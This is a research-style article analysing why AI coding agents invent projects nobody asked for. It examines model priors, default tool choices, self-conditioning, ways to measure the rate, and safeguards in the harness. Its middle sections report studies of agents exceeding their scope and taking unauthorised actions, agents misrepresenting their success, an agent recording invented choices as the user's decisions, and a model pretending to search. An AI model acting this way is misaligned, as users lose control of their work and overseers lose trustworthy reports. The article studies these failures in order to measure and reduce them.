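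The same arithmetic applies to a model that uses only part of the prompt. If it uses four of the eight details, the factor is 10⁴, which cancels the prior and leaves even odds. If it uses three, the Flask app is favored 10 to 1.

The prior is therefore a good explanation only when the request is vague or missing. The long prompt for the tween engine probably contained many more than eight useful details, so no reasonable prior could have turned it into a request for a trading bot. The model must have used almost none of the prompt or never received it. The prior can then help explain what the agent built, but the failure needs another explanation.

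The formula models an agent's behaviour by predicting how its choices should change with the prior and the context. There is no evidence here that a language model keeps a list of candidate tasks and multiplies probabilities. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a task develops over many tokens.

The prior probability of a request also depends on the product. A request for a sonnet is common in a chatbot and rare in a coding agent, whose system prompt is about software. The Strava viewer in *Major hallucination?* is a plausible demonstration project for an app builder, though the prior Gemini 2.5 assigns to such a request is unknown.

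### What models write when nobody asks for anything

One way to observe a model's prior is to remove the request and see what the model writes. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a request and stopped. They then sent that request back to the model as if a user had typed it, and recorded the answer. They collected 4 million requests this way.

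Over half of the requests in the larger model's set were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The two programming requests that the paper prints in English could come from the first weeks of a Python course. One is for a program that adds up a customer's order with 8% sales tax. The other, from a model specialised in code, is for a function that extracts the domain from each email address in a list. Xu and colleagues chose these examples as representative, so we can't use them to work out what share of the programming requests were beginners' exercises.

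When the researchers put a system prompt about helping with coding problems before the empty user turn, the model wrote coding requests. A coding agent's system prompt should narrow the model's prior over user requests in the same way.

An agent that has lost its request is in a slightly different position from Llama 3 in the Magpie experiment, because the harness normally prompts it for the assistant's next step, not for a user's message. The summariser behind Cursor's false summaries is a closer match. If it reached its heading "Primary Request and Intent" with no conversation to describe, it was doing almost the same thing as Llama 3.

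In 2025, the researcher Jack Morris took a larger sample of about 10 million responses from gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. He reported a strong bias towards mathematics and code, according to Abed K's *What GPT-OSS20b Outputs Tell Us About Its Training and Behavior*. Abed K then prompted the same model with single everyday words. "Pasta" led to a graphical interface written with PyQt, a Python toolkit, and "Spirit" led to game objects in Java.

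Abed K's test is much weaker evidence than its stated million runs suggest, because the analysis covers only ten outputs and gpt-oss-20b itself labeled their topics. Abed K also switched off the role markers that OpenAI says the model needs to work properly, and thinks Morris probably left them out too. Coding agents keep such markers, so the test mainly shows what this model generates without its usual format.

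The model did not act as an agent in either of these experiments. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times for ten cycles. It could store memories and message the operator but could not run code.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent trails. It then wrote a Python simulation that it couldn't run, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in it. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about itself in all three of its runs. Grok 4 did something different in each run.

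So the models don't all share one prior. Each model's consistency may be partly due to the settings, since Szeider ran all six with very little randomness. His system prompt also told the agents to choose something to explore, which a coding agent's system prompt normally doesn't do.

A similar pattern appeared in a 2026 experiment in which two copies of GPT-5.2 talked to each other for 30 turns after an open invitation such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." They drifted into designing procedures and frameworks with version numbers. When the system prompt forbade frameworks and decision trees, the conversation began normally but had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. Other companies' models drifted in different directions, and some got stuck saying goodbye to each other.

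The ant algorithm and the frameworks don't look like tutorials. But like the agents in the Cursor reports, the agents behind them started producing something nobody had asked for. The tendency to start without being asked and the choice of project may have different causes in training.

### Defaults that researchers have measured

Models also fill smaller gaps by default, and these are easier to measure. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for various projects and collected 100 responses per model for each project. Their prompts didn't name a language or a library (a package of ready-made code).

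For a web server in Python, 88% of the responses used Flask, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative that was gaining popularity much faster. The researchers then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because speed matters. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs.

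When Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages for each of these projects, the top recommendation matched the language the models mostly used in only 7 of 40 cases. The models seem to have had information against using Python and written Python anyway, as we would expect if Python were a strong default. However, all eight models are now old, and they ran without a harness or existing files.

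Existing files make a large difference to which tools an agent chooses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to real projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning an outside library the project hadn't used before, and the libraries overall were surprisingly diverse. In the formula's terms, the project's files are strong evidence about which tools belong there.

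Newer models have different defaults. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests that didn't name a tool, such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). For connecting JavaScript programs to databases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the established tool Prisma 79% of the time. The newer Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a younger tool.

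Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5. The model picked GitHub Actions for automated builds and Stripe for payments in every case, but it wrote its own code more often than earlier models. For caching, which stores results for reuse, the share of custom solutions rose from 0% with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5. Amplifying sells this kind of analysis to tool makers, but it ran the same prompts on the same starter projects, so the comparison between models is reasonably fair.

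These shifts count against the simplest version of the frequency argument. Old tutorials about Prisma and the caching tool Redis stayed on the web between one model and the next, so either the newer training text had a disproportionate effect or the developers changed something in post-training. Because defaults change between models, a claim like "models always fall back on Flask" may already be out of date.

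Models repeat ideas as well as tools. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and scored how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

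Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share words and format even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. They gave newer models nearly the same request, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used the comparison to a river. Many less common comparisons also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier.

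The critics also calculated an effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of idea i. This is the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied. It was 6.23 for all the answers and 1.86 for those that settled on a single metaphor. The critics chose time as a topic because Jiang and colleagues had used it, and it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

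A prior can usefully be pictured as one dominant idea with a long tail of less likely ones. Such a prior would produce many inventions of the same kind and an occasional strange one. The Cursor user with the video link listed five projects, three of them in Flask. This fits the picture, but five projects are far too few to establish a distribution.

### When a request is close to something common

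A prior could also distort a task without replacing it. In *Vibe Coding Experiment Failures*, Sweigart (2025) pretended he couldn't code and asked ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for small programs. When he asked for pinball, they gave him Pong, an early video game in which a ball bounces between two paddles. He had to add that he didn't want Pong and that the game needed flippers and gravity. He also told the models not to draw the blobs in a lava lamp as circles, but he reports that they drew perfect circles.

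Sweigart concluded that the models regress to common programs. The pinball case fits the formula well, because a short request for pinball also partly fits Pong, since both games have a ball, something to hit it with and a score. A much higher prior for Pong could outweigh pinball's better fit to the request.

But lack of skill would often produce the same result. A circle takes one drawing command, while blobs that merge and separate require difficult geometry. The models also failed at an abacus and a combination lock, where they attempted the right program but got it wrong. Even the corrected requests didn't produce a working pinball game, so the model may have written Pong partly because that was a game it could write.

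Sweigart set out to collect failures, so his list can't show how often they happen, and the models he tested are more than a year old. Those models also stayed close to the requested subject. When asked for pinball, for example, they produced another game with a ball.

### Three possible sources

A model might pick up these habits at several stages of training. The table shows what we would expect an agent without a task to do, based on each source. These expectations are inferences from the material, not measurements.

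| Source | Typical material | Inventions it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, books and public code | Small complete apps from tutorials, but also parts of ordinary products |
| Synthetic instruction data | Requests and answers that a model wrote | Self-contained exercises with a neat specification |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks with automatic scoring | Fixes for an imagined code base, or a general readiness to start work |

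Pre-training is the most obvious place for a model to learn from tutorials. Microsoft AI (2026) reports a pre-training mixture of 30 trillion tokens for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, drawn from the web, public GitHub code, books, academic papers, news and other sources. The company added no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove any already in its sources. A model trained this way could still learn from Flask tutorials written by people.

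Python's prevalence on GitHub doesn't fully explain how often models choose it. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only recently became the most used language there by number of contributors. An even sample of GitHub should therefore have produced a more balanced mix of languages than the models wrote. The researchers suspect that model developers either favoured Python when selecting training text or encouraged it in post-training.

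Synthetic instruction data could pass patterns from one model to the next. Magpie was designed to create such data, and other developers can train their models on the requests that Llama 3 produced. Older methods may narrow the range of requests further. When Xu and colleagues used Self-Instruct, which starts from a small set of seed requests, the new requests mostly followed the patterns of the seeds. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data as one possible reason different companies' models repeat each other, but leave the cause open.

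It is also unclear how a model learns to write requests at all. Developers often score a model only on its answers during this part of training, and Magpie works even with models trained that way. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model retains an "implicit memorization" of the requests it saw, and leave the question to future research.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, probably has more to do with why agents start projects nobody requested. Szeider attributes this behaviour in GPT-5 and o3 to a training bias towards completing tasks and producing deliverables, but his experiment can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data. Reinforcement learning is a less convincing explanation for why the projects look like tutorials. At least one public set of practice tasks combines a coding agent's system prompt with a GitHub issue,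 which reports a problem in an existing program. A model that fell back on this material should invent a bug to fix in somebody's large project, not a new blog.

The 2026 experiment with conversing models also tested OLMo, whose developers publish versions from different points in training, so the stages can be compared. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, the two copies repeated empty offers of help. After the next stage, which trains the model on preferences between answers, their conversations were more varied and included Flask tutorials. Many conversations between the later reinforcement-learning versions ended in short meditative phrases.

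All these versions share the same pre-training, so the material for the tutorials was presumably in all of them, and post-training affected whether they produced it. But the experiment used only about five conversations per version, and both participants were playing the assistant, so it is weak evidence about how a coding agent with tools behaves.

### Inventions that no beginners' course would include

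The trading bot and the UniApp shop are the best-known problems for the tutorial explanation. A bot with separate files for its broker, its risk rules and a scanner for price dips is more elaborate than a first exercise, though trading bots are a popular hobby project. Its use of Python is less surprising. Twist and colleagues included a low-latency trading platform among the projects they considered unsuitable for Python, and five of the eight models still used Python for it in all 100 responses. That result helps explain why an agent writing a trading program would choose Python, but not why it started writing one in a Flutter project.

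The blind-box shop, with its admin system, looks less like a tutorial. The repository in *Chat includes info from an unknown repo* also looked like a working product. If Cursor's staff are right that the model made it up, an invented project can look like any kind of project.

We can keep the explanation if we extend it beyond tutorials, since pre-training also includes ordinary product code. A project that seems obscure to an English-speaking developer may be common in Chinese code, so a user can't judge how likely a project is under the model's prior by how familiar it looks.

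If any invented project can count as "common in training", no project could disprove the wider version of the explanation. Testing it requires a measure of the prior that doesn't depend on the invented projects.

Measuring the prior wouldn't be enough to explain the UniApp case. The agent's context was presumably full of Rust code and text about HTTP messages, which would far outweigh even a fairly high prior for Chinese shop projects. Unless that context was missing or the shop's files had got into it, the model must have stopped using it effectively.

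Invented projects might also look like tutorials because an agent with no information about a real project has to build something self-contained. It can create app.py and a page of example data without knowing anything about the user. If it invents a repair to a payment system, its first attempt to open the payment files will fail, and the agent may stop or the user may notice. Tutorials are self-contained because their readers also start without an existing project, so the resemblance may come partly from this shared constraint and not from copying.

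Users' reports may also exaggerate the pattern, because a to-do list or a Flask login is easy to recognise as a standard exercise. When an agent invents a fragment of an ordinary company's software, the user might instead report it as somebody else's data or take it for a mistaken answer about their own project.

### How a wrong start keeps going

Once an agent has written a file, that file is part of the context for the next step. In the worked example, a detailed prompt gave the animation engine odds of 10,000 to 1. Suppose the agent nevertheless writes three files for a Flask app, each 1,000 times as likely in a Flask project as in an animation engine. Together they contribute a factor of 10⁹, which outweighs the user's prompt and makes the odds 100,000 to 1 for the Flask app, even though the prompt is still in the context.

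This calculation mistakenly counts the files as evidence of what the user wanted, even though the agent wrote them. A language model may make this mistake because, in most of its training text, the work that follows a request is work on that request. In that kind of text, three Flask files are good evidence that somebody asked for Flask.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler form of this effect. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

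The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model became. The conversations were all the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long records, but no better with errors in them. Even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect after a correct record but got worse as errors were added.

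Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Also, the record leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, so the model handles each turn more independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer to earlier answers.

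This limits how far self-conditioning can explain invented projects, because current coding agents usually reason before acting. Keeping a running total is also very different from choosing a task. In the experiment, the model always has the word and the dictionary, so it can do the next step correctly without relying on its earlier outputs, but an agent that returns to a half-built project has to look at the earlier files, if only to make the new ones fit. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one where the agent shops on a website.

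*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) distinguishes processing the current item from keeping a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text into the conversation harmed the counter far more than the processing. If something similar holds for coding, an agent could write each file competently while losing track of what the files are for. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models don't recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

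That finding is too strong as a general rule for coding agents. Two of the Cursor agents with false summaries stopped to ask the user, although both did so before building anything, when there were few or no wrong files. The agent in the reverse-engineering case carried on, but this wasn't self-conditioning in the narrow sense, because the false task appeared in its context as the user's request, not as its own earlier mistake.

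In the UniApp case, the agent's tendency to continue from what is already in its context may matter more. Because a model chooses tokens partly at random, it can occasionally choose an unlikely one, such as the first part of a file path from the wrong kind of project. It then completes the path to fit that beginning. Once the first wrong path was in the context, later tool calls could continue from it. The failed reads should have corrected the agent, but an error message that repeats a path also adds it to the context again. This would explain how one wrong path led to a design document. It doesn't explain why the agent produced the first wrong path, or rule out that the path came from something other than random sampling.

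### Is "momentum" a good name for it?

"Training-data momentum" combines two claims: that frequent training patterns influence which task an agent starts, and that they keep the agent on it. The evidence for the first is fairly good for models' general defaults. Models measurably favour some tools and ideas over others, and some models produce projects or programming exercises when nobody has asked for anything. Attributing a particular invented project to training patterns is always an inference.

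Once an agent is under way, the text it has just written is probably the strongest influence on what it does next, so the second claim names the wrong cause, or at least only one of two. A new conversation removes that text but leaves the prior unchanged. When the user with the video link tried again, the agent came up with a different project, so whatever had kept it on the previous one was gone. Sinha and colleagues also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning by removing earlier turns from the context.

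An experiment could separate the influence of the context from that of the model. Researchers could take a session in which an agent has begun the wrong project, restore the original request at the top, and delete the files and messages from the wrong project. If the agent then does what the user asked, the context was keeping it on the wrong project. If it starts the same wrong project again, the cause lies in the model or in some part of the context that the researchers missed.

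Testing the role of training directly would require training two copies of an open model on data that differs only in the number of Flask tutorials, then giving both a prompt with the request removed and counting the Flask apps they invent. None of the studies here did this. For its own Composer models, Cursor could run an easier test by counting how many shops like the UniApp one appear in the training text it can access.

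## How often does it happen, and how could it be measured?

Users' reports show that coding agents sometimes work on projects nobody requested, and that this continued from autumn 2025 until at least July 2026. Most of the reports come from Cursor users, but the problem isn't limited to Cursor. In *Agent response for user input that wasn't mine*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an agent working on a personal website suddenly produced a long text about setting up SSH jump servers, which people log in to in order to reach other machines.

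Forum reports can't show how often this happens, because they don't include the total number of cases or sessions. Suppose ten users report an invented project in a month when the product runs 10 million sessions. If users report half of all cases, there were 20 cases, or 1 in 500,000 sessions. If they report one case in a hundred, there were 1,000 cases, or 1 in 10,000 sessions. Users are also more likely to post about striking cases, such as the trading bot, than about an invented feature that happens to suit the project.

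The reports cluster around certain product versions. At least six users got false Flask summaries from releases of November 2025. *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?* describes agents "making up new goals" in March 2026, and the trading bot came from a build dated 6 July. Some clustering would appear even if the rate never changed, because people who update promptly are all on the same version in any given week. But prompt updating can't explain why unrelated users got nearly the same Flask project.

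### Claims without a denominator

The highest figure anyone has given comes from Carlvon1800, who wrote in July 2026 that Cursor was returning material from unrelated projects in "around 80% of the requests". This is one user's impression with no count to support it, and it could reflect ten requests or a hundred. The requests may also have shared a conversation, in which case one bad summary could have affected many of them. The figure also covers any answer with the wrong language or data, whether or not the agent started a project.

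The same user had seen the problem "maybe twice in a few years" before that. The increase is more informative than the 80% alone because it suggests that something had changed in the user's setup or Cursor's service. It still doesn't show how often other users have the problem, since people for whom everything works have no reason to post.

In the trading-bot thread, Cursor's staff wrote that such hallucinations are "much rarer" when the user selects a frontier model than on Auto. They may have internal figures, but they published none. Counting forum reports wouldn't test the claim, because the counts also depend on how much each option is used. If nine in ten sessions ran on Auto, Auto would produce nine times as many reports even if the hallucination rates were equal.

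### What the published counts measure

Several groups have counted unrequested work or related failures, but none of the resulting figures is for invented tasks alone. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to what the agent had done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, looked for agents that misreport their success or weaken the review of their work. For the June 2026 system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a monitoring model to grade simulated continuations of its employees' coding sessions. Lim and Neo tested agents directly for overeager behavior, as did Qu and colleagues.

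| Source | What the number counts | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% of episodes | Scope overrun |
| Tang and colleagues | Agent lost earlier context | 4.3% of episodes | A possible cause of invented tasks |
| Transluce | Agent seriously misrepresented its success | 1.8% of 4,990 sessions | Something else |
| Lim and Neo | Agent changed files when the user only asked questions | 6 to 31 of 100 runs, depending on the model | Scope overrun |
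| Qu and colleagues | Agent took an unauthorised action | 5.4–27.7% of runs in three harnesses, 0.2–4.5% in a fourth | Scope overrun |
| OpenAI | Agent did something the user would strongly object to | More often than GPT-5.5, though absolute rates were "low" | Several kinds of misconduct |

The violation rates in UnderspecBench also include wrong targets and excess actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue and gives no rate. It scores each incident partly on how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its scope, so an agent that sincerely believed a trading bot was its assignment should score low.

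Tang and colleagues' percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, and they counted an episode only if the user complained in the chat. Their categories could also hide invented tasks. The researchers built the categories from the episodes themselves, and merged one candidate that covered only 0.11% of episodes, or about 18, into a similar one. A similar number of invented projects could be included under "misread developer intent" or "self-initiated overreach" without being identified. The researchers have published their labels, along with quotations from sessions whose licences allow it, so anyone could search for such cases.

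In one case from Transluce's scoring rubric, an agent used a tool to ask the user sixteen questions about a plan. The tool was broken and returned an empty answer each time. The agent wrote down a specific choice for every question and committed the list as the user's decisions. The agent had effectively invented instructions, but Transluce counts the case as overselling because the agent claimed that the user had made the choices.

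*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, comes closest to documenting invented tasks in a large dataset. A model rated how well each session had gone, and the researchers read the 50 with the lowest ratings. Work "entirely unrelated to the user's actual request" was among the most common failures. The researchers don't say how many of the 50 sessions it covered, and in the session they print as an example, the agent was trying to fix the right project but kept changing the wrong setting of an animation.

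SWE-chat probably undercounts invented tasks. Its logging tool publishes a session together with the code the user commits, so if the user abandons all of a session's output, that session never enters the data. Users are likely to abandon a project unrelated to their request. The same gap affects other studies, because Transluce's 1.8% figure, Lim and Neo's test sessions and over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions all come from SWE-chat.

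### A test that would measure it

An experiment avoids these gaps, because the researchers know what the agent received and keep every run. The basic design tests four kinds of request in each of two kinds of workspace. One is an empty folder, and the other holds a half-finished converter for a Norwegian harbour's tide tables, with a list of remaining steps. An agent is unlikely to build such a rare project by chance.

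| What the model receives | Reasonable behaviour in the empty folder | Reasonable behaviour in the converter's folder |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | Does the task | Does the task |
| "Continue" | Asks what to continue | Takes the next step on the list, or asks |
| A user message with no text | Asks or stops | Asks, stops or proposes the next step |
| A request overwritten with binary data | Reports that it can't read the request | Reports that it can't read the request |

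The last row imitates the Cursor case with the video link. Testing a false summary about a Flask app would need a separate experiment, because an agent that obeys planted text is following its context rather than inventing a task.

The researchers could create the damaged requests by putting a small program between the harness and the model. The program has to edit the user's message in every call, or the original request would reappear when the harness resends the conversation. It can also save the raw input and output of each call.

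Other parts of the design can come from Qu and colleagues' benchmark. Their paired prompts differ only in the passage under study. They log the agent's built-in file tools as well as its shell commands, because edits made with those tools never pass through the shell, and they compare the files before and after each run. They also found that wording can hide the effect. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't spell out what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. The test prompts should therefore leave out any mention of scope, and they shouldn't invite questions either.

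Each run then gets one of five labels: the agent does the requested task, asks a question, stops, infers a task from the files, or invents one. Ji and colleagues further divide the runs in which the agent takes no action into clarification, refusal, deferment (such as offering a plan) and empty output. This matters because an agent that returns nothing hasn't noticed the problem the way an agent that asks a good question has.

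An agent may also notice that it is being tested, since an empty message in an empty folder looks like a test. Lim and Neo reduced this problem by cutting off real sessions partway and having a model play the user from there. When a judge compared these continuations with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions. The same approach could supply more populated workspaces, with the request removed at the cut.

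### Classifying projects without knowing the condition

A rater who knows that the request was empty will readily call the result invented, so the rating needs two people who aren't told what the model received. The first sees only the files that the agent created or changed and describes the project in one line, such as "a web service with a login". The second gets this line and a shuffled list of ten tasks, and picks the one that matches or "none of these". The list contains the original request, the next steps that the converter's files support, and tasks from other experiments.

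Once the labels are final, the researchers add back the condition for each run. They count a task labeled "none of these" as invented if the logs contain no other source for it. If a task matches the remaining steps and the agent had access to the files, they count it as inferred from the files. When both the folder and the request were empty, they count any project as invented, even a tide-table converter.

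Raters need written rules for small edits before they start. In Lim and Neo's questions-only test, a human annotator agreed with the automatic judge in 7 of 10 cases, without knowing the judge's decisions or which model had produced each run. All three disagreements were about edits to comments or documents that didn't affect how the program ran. An agent that only wrote an unrequested README would cause the same disagreement. Raters also need a "can't tell" option, which Lim and Neo's annotator used twice in another part of the test.

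### How many runs?

The cells with damaged requests may need only a few hundred runs each. If an agent invents a task in 20 of 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 15%, which is enough to tell a common behaviour from a rare one.

The cells with full requests need far more, because the expected number of cases is close to zero. If each run has a probability *p* of containing an invented task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

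(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If *n* runs contain no invented task, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate *p* is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*, which is known as the rule of three. For 30,000 runs, the upper bound is about 1 in 10,000. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,350 of those sessions would contain an invented task.

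Independence matters here because the fault may depend on how a prompt is worded. Suppose it occurs only with certain wordings, which appear in about one prompt in a hundred. A test that runs 30 prompts 1,000 times each has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of including none of them, and more repetitions won't help. Running 30,000 different prompts once each would give much better evidence.

Missed cases also weaken the bound. If the raters recognise only 80% of invented tasks, finding none in 30,000 runs gives a bound of 3/(0.8 × 30,000), or 1 in 8,000. Runs that stop after the first few actions would also miss cases like canardleteer's, in which the agent switched to the blind-box shop after it had already searched, tested and edited the right project.

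### Per session or per lost request?

The cells with damaged requests measure how often an agent invents a task once its request is gone. A user deciding whether to trust the product wants to know how often it happens in an ordinary session. The two are related by

P(invents) = P(lost) × P(invents | lost) + P(intact) × P(invents | intact).

Liu, Qiu and colleagues found context summarisation in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, or about a million in their sample. Suppose the harness loses the request in 1 in 10,000 of these, and the agent then invents a task 40% of the time. Both numbers are made up. Invented tasks would then arise this way in about 1 in 320,000 of all sessions, or some 42 cases in the sample. Hardly any users would see the problem, even though the agent would invent a task in 40% of laboratory tests that removed the request.

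The two rates also respond to different changes. If the vendor halves the number of lost requests, the first term halves and the 40% doesn't change. If users start working in longer sessions, the harness summarises more often, and the rate per session can rise even if the model stays the same. Comparing two models by their rates per session is therefore misleading when one is used for longer sessions.

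Liu, Qiu and colleagues couldn't count invented tasks, because their data contain no prompts or outputs. A vendor that stores this text could count them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replays real conversations up to a user's message, has a new model write the next response, and reports misbehaviour per 100,000 turns. Their main results are for ChatGPT and cover disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They set about 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to be able to detect new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 turns without a case.

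Replaying real coding sessions twice, once with the request intact and once with it removed, would estimate both conditional probabilities in the formula. It wouldn't estimate P(lost), which depends on the harness. To measure that, the vendor would have to compare what users typed with what the model received. Replay can also be badly wrong about rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4 using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system. For rarer failures, they suggest oversampling conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. For invented tasks, those would be sessions with a recent summary, a cancelled request or a very large tool result.

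## What reduces the risk, and how good is the evidence?

Developers can lower the rate of invented tasks by reducing how often requests are lost, P(lost), or how often the agent invents a task when it has no clear request, P(invents | lost). Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested both approaches against related failures, such as dropped instructions and wrong guesses about a real task, but none counted invented tasks.

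### Keeping the request in the context

The simplest check runs in the harness before each model call. The harness has a record of what the user typed, so it can check that those words are in the text it is about to send, and that the message isn't empty or mostly binary data. If either check fails, the harness can stop with an error. This would probably have caught the Cursor case with the video link. It would have helped less in the Strava case, because "continue" is a valid message. There the harness would also have had to detect that the user had cancelled the only earlier request.

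Summarisation needs a different safeguard, because the harness removes old messages on purpose. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across summaries, keeps the original task prompt and adds the summary as a separate message. In a long coding session, the agent may have finished the first request hours ago, so the harness should keep later requests too. It should copy only what the user typed, because restoring a prompt full of video data word for word would also restore the problem.

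In benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues, summaries lost rules even though the prompt explicitly asked the summariser to keep constraints that should persist. Saving the full conversation to a file that the agent could open didn't improve benchmark scores, and one model did worse. The request therefore probably has to be in the context, not just on disk.

Wang and colleagues tested keeping a user's lasting instructions in a separate list. A small language model reads only the user's messages and copies any such instructions into the list, which the harness appends to every summary. When the researchers inserted lasting instructions into long conversations, the list kept 90–95% of them, compared with 1–12% for ordinary summaries. They then had a model choose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. It chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and about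 54% without it, little better than guessing. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

This is the best evidence for storing instructions outside the summary, although it concerns conditions on a task rather than the task itself. Storing the task should be easier, since the harness can copy the user's messages without using a model. An agent can still fail to follow a restored instruction, as sometimes happened in the inbox experiment.

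Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, replayed one real session from just before its first summary, when the agent had planned a fix for a problem with copying text from a terminal but hadn't written any code. The agent carried out the plan in all 15 runs without summarisation, in 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary, and in 24 of 35 with the researchers' own tool, which keeps every user message and all the agent's visible text word for word. A second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, carried out the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a variant of the tool and in none with an ordinary summary.

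The tool differs from an ordinary summary in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much the user's exact words contributed. The runs that changed course were also still working on the user's problem. The most relevant result for missing requests comes from a small pilot with a third tool, which cut the user's request off partway. In five of ten runs, GPT-6.1 Terra stopped and asked the user to finish the message. An agent may notice a request that is cut off more easily than one that is missing entirely.

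### Removing what the summary made up

Restoring the request doesn't remove a false task from the summary, so the agent may have two tasks to choose from. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) added a step that checks each summary entry for a source. A second model estimates whether the entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary, and the harness deletes entries that probably don't. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across four combinations of benchmark and model. The check cost less than $0.002 per task.

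Min and Chen also found no source for 86.1% of the entries under the heading "Pending user asks". This figure overstates the rate of invention because the check doesn't count the user's instruction as a source, so even a correct restatement of it fails. The check leaves the instruction out because it stays in the context anyway. Entries without a source were correct almost as often as the others, 90.6% against 92.2%. The check therefore deletes a lot of true information, which is safe only as long as the agent can still read the original request.

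A false summary about a Python README would probably fail this check the first time. If it passed once, the next check would trace it to the previous summary and keep it. Min and Chen tested only tasks with a single instruction. In an ordinary coding session, the check would have to treat every real user message as a source.

### Training agents to ask

For vague requests, the most direct way to reduce the risk is to train the model to ask useful questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to question the user before a separate agent starts fixing a bug. Its four-part reward favored questions that the bug report didn't already answer, that weren't generic, that a user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of detail most closely linked to success, above all error messages.

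The researchers tested it on 250 bug reports from which they had removed details.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance difference between incomplete and complete reports. The version trained without the reward for answerable questions performed barely better than not asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this is because unanswerable questions clutter the context.

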